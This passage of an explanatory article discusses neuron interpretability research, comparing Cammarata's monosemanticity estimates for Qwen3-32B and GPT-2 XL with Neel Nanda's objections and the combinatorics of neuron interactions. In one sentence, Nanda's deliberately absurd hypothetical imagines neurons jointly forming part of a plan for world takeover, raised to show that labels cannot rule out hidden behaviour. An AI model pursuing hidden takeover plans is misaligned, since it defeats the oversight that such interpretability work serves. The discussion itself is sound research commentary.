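Cammarata now thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have a common theme. He had helped establish the common view that superposition causes networks to pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and he now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata explains other cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and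 gains related meanings. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles, because the two can mean different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

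He also returned to GPT-2 XL, whose neurons he had tried to interpret at OpenAI in 2023. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, he could explain only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons then, but now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points, which matters much less than how strictly he judged whether a neuron had one meaning. The tools also changed between the two attempts. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, partly because they come from different models.

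Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

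Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, including what it does in combination with other neurons. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

The objection holds even if every label is accurate, because a label describes what makes a neuron fire, while an interaction depends on how later layers use the neurons' outputs. Like the pair of exact copies discussed earlier, the neurons for pointed objects and socks could be additive, super-additive or sub-additive with the same labels.

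Combinations of neurons are also less legible than individual neurons. If 70% of neurons have one main meaning and these are spread independently, only 49% of pairs consist of two such neurons, and fewer than 3% of sets of ten consist entirely of them. If 90% do, the figures are 81% and 35%. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labeling every neuron would still leave almost all their joint effects unmeasured.

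Parts of a network can combine predictably without being interpretable. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and the score is a linear function of the result, the matrix could be split into random pieces whose effects on the score would add up exactly, even though none of the pieces would mean anything.

Cammarata's partial reply is that explanations constrain one another. Each neuron reads from earlier neurons and writes to later ones, so a mistaken label should become harder to maintain as researchers label the neurons around it. If he is right, the labels of later neurons could supply the missing information about how the network combines two earlier signals. Researchers could test this by giving someone the labels of two neurons and of the later neurons that read them, and asking for the sign and size of $I$ before anyone performs the joint ablation. The predictions would need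 to beat forecasts made from the weights alone, on neurons whose interactions were not used to write the labels.
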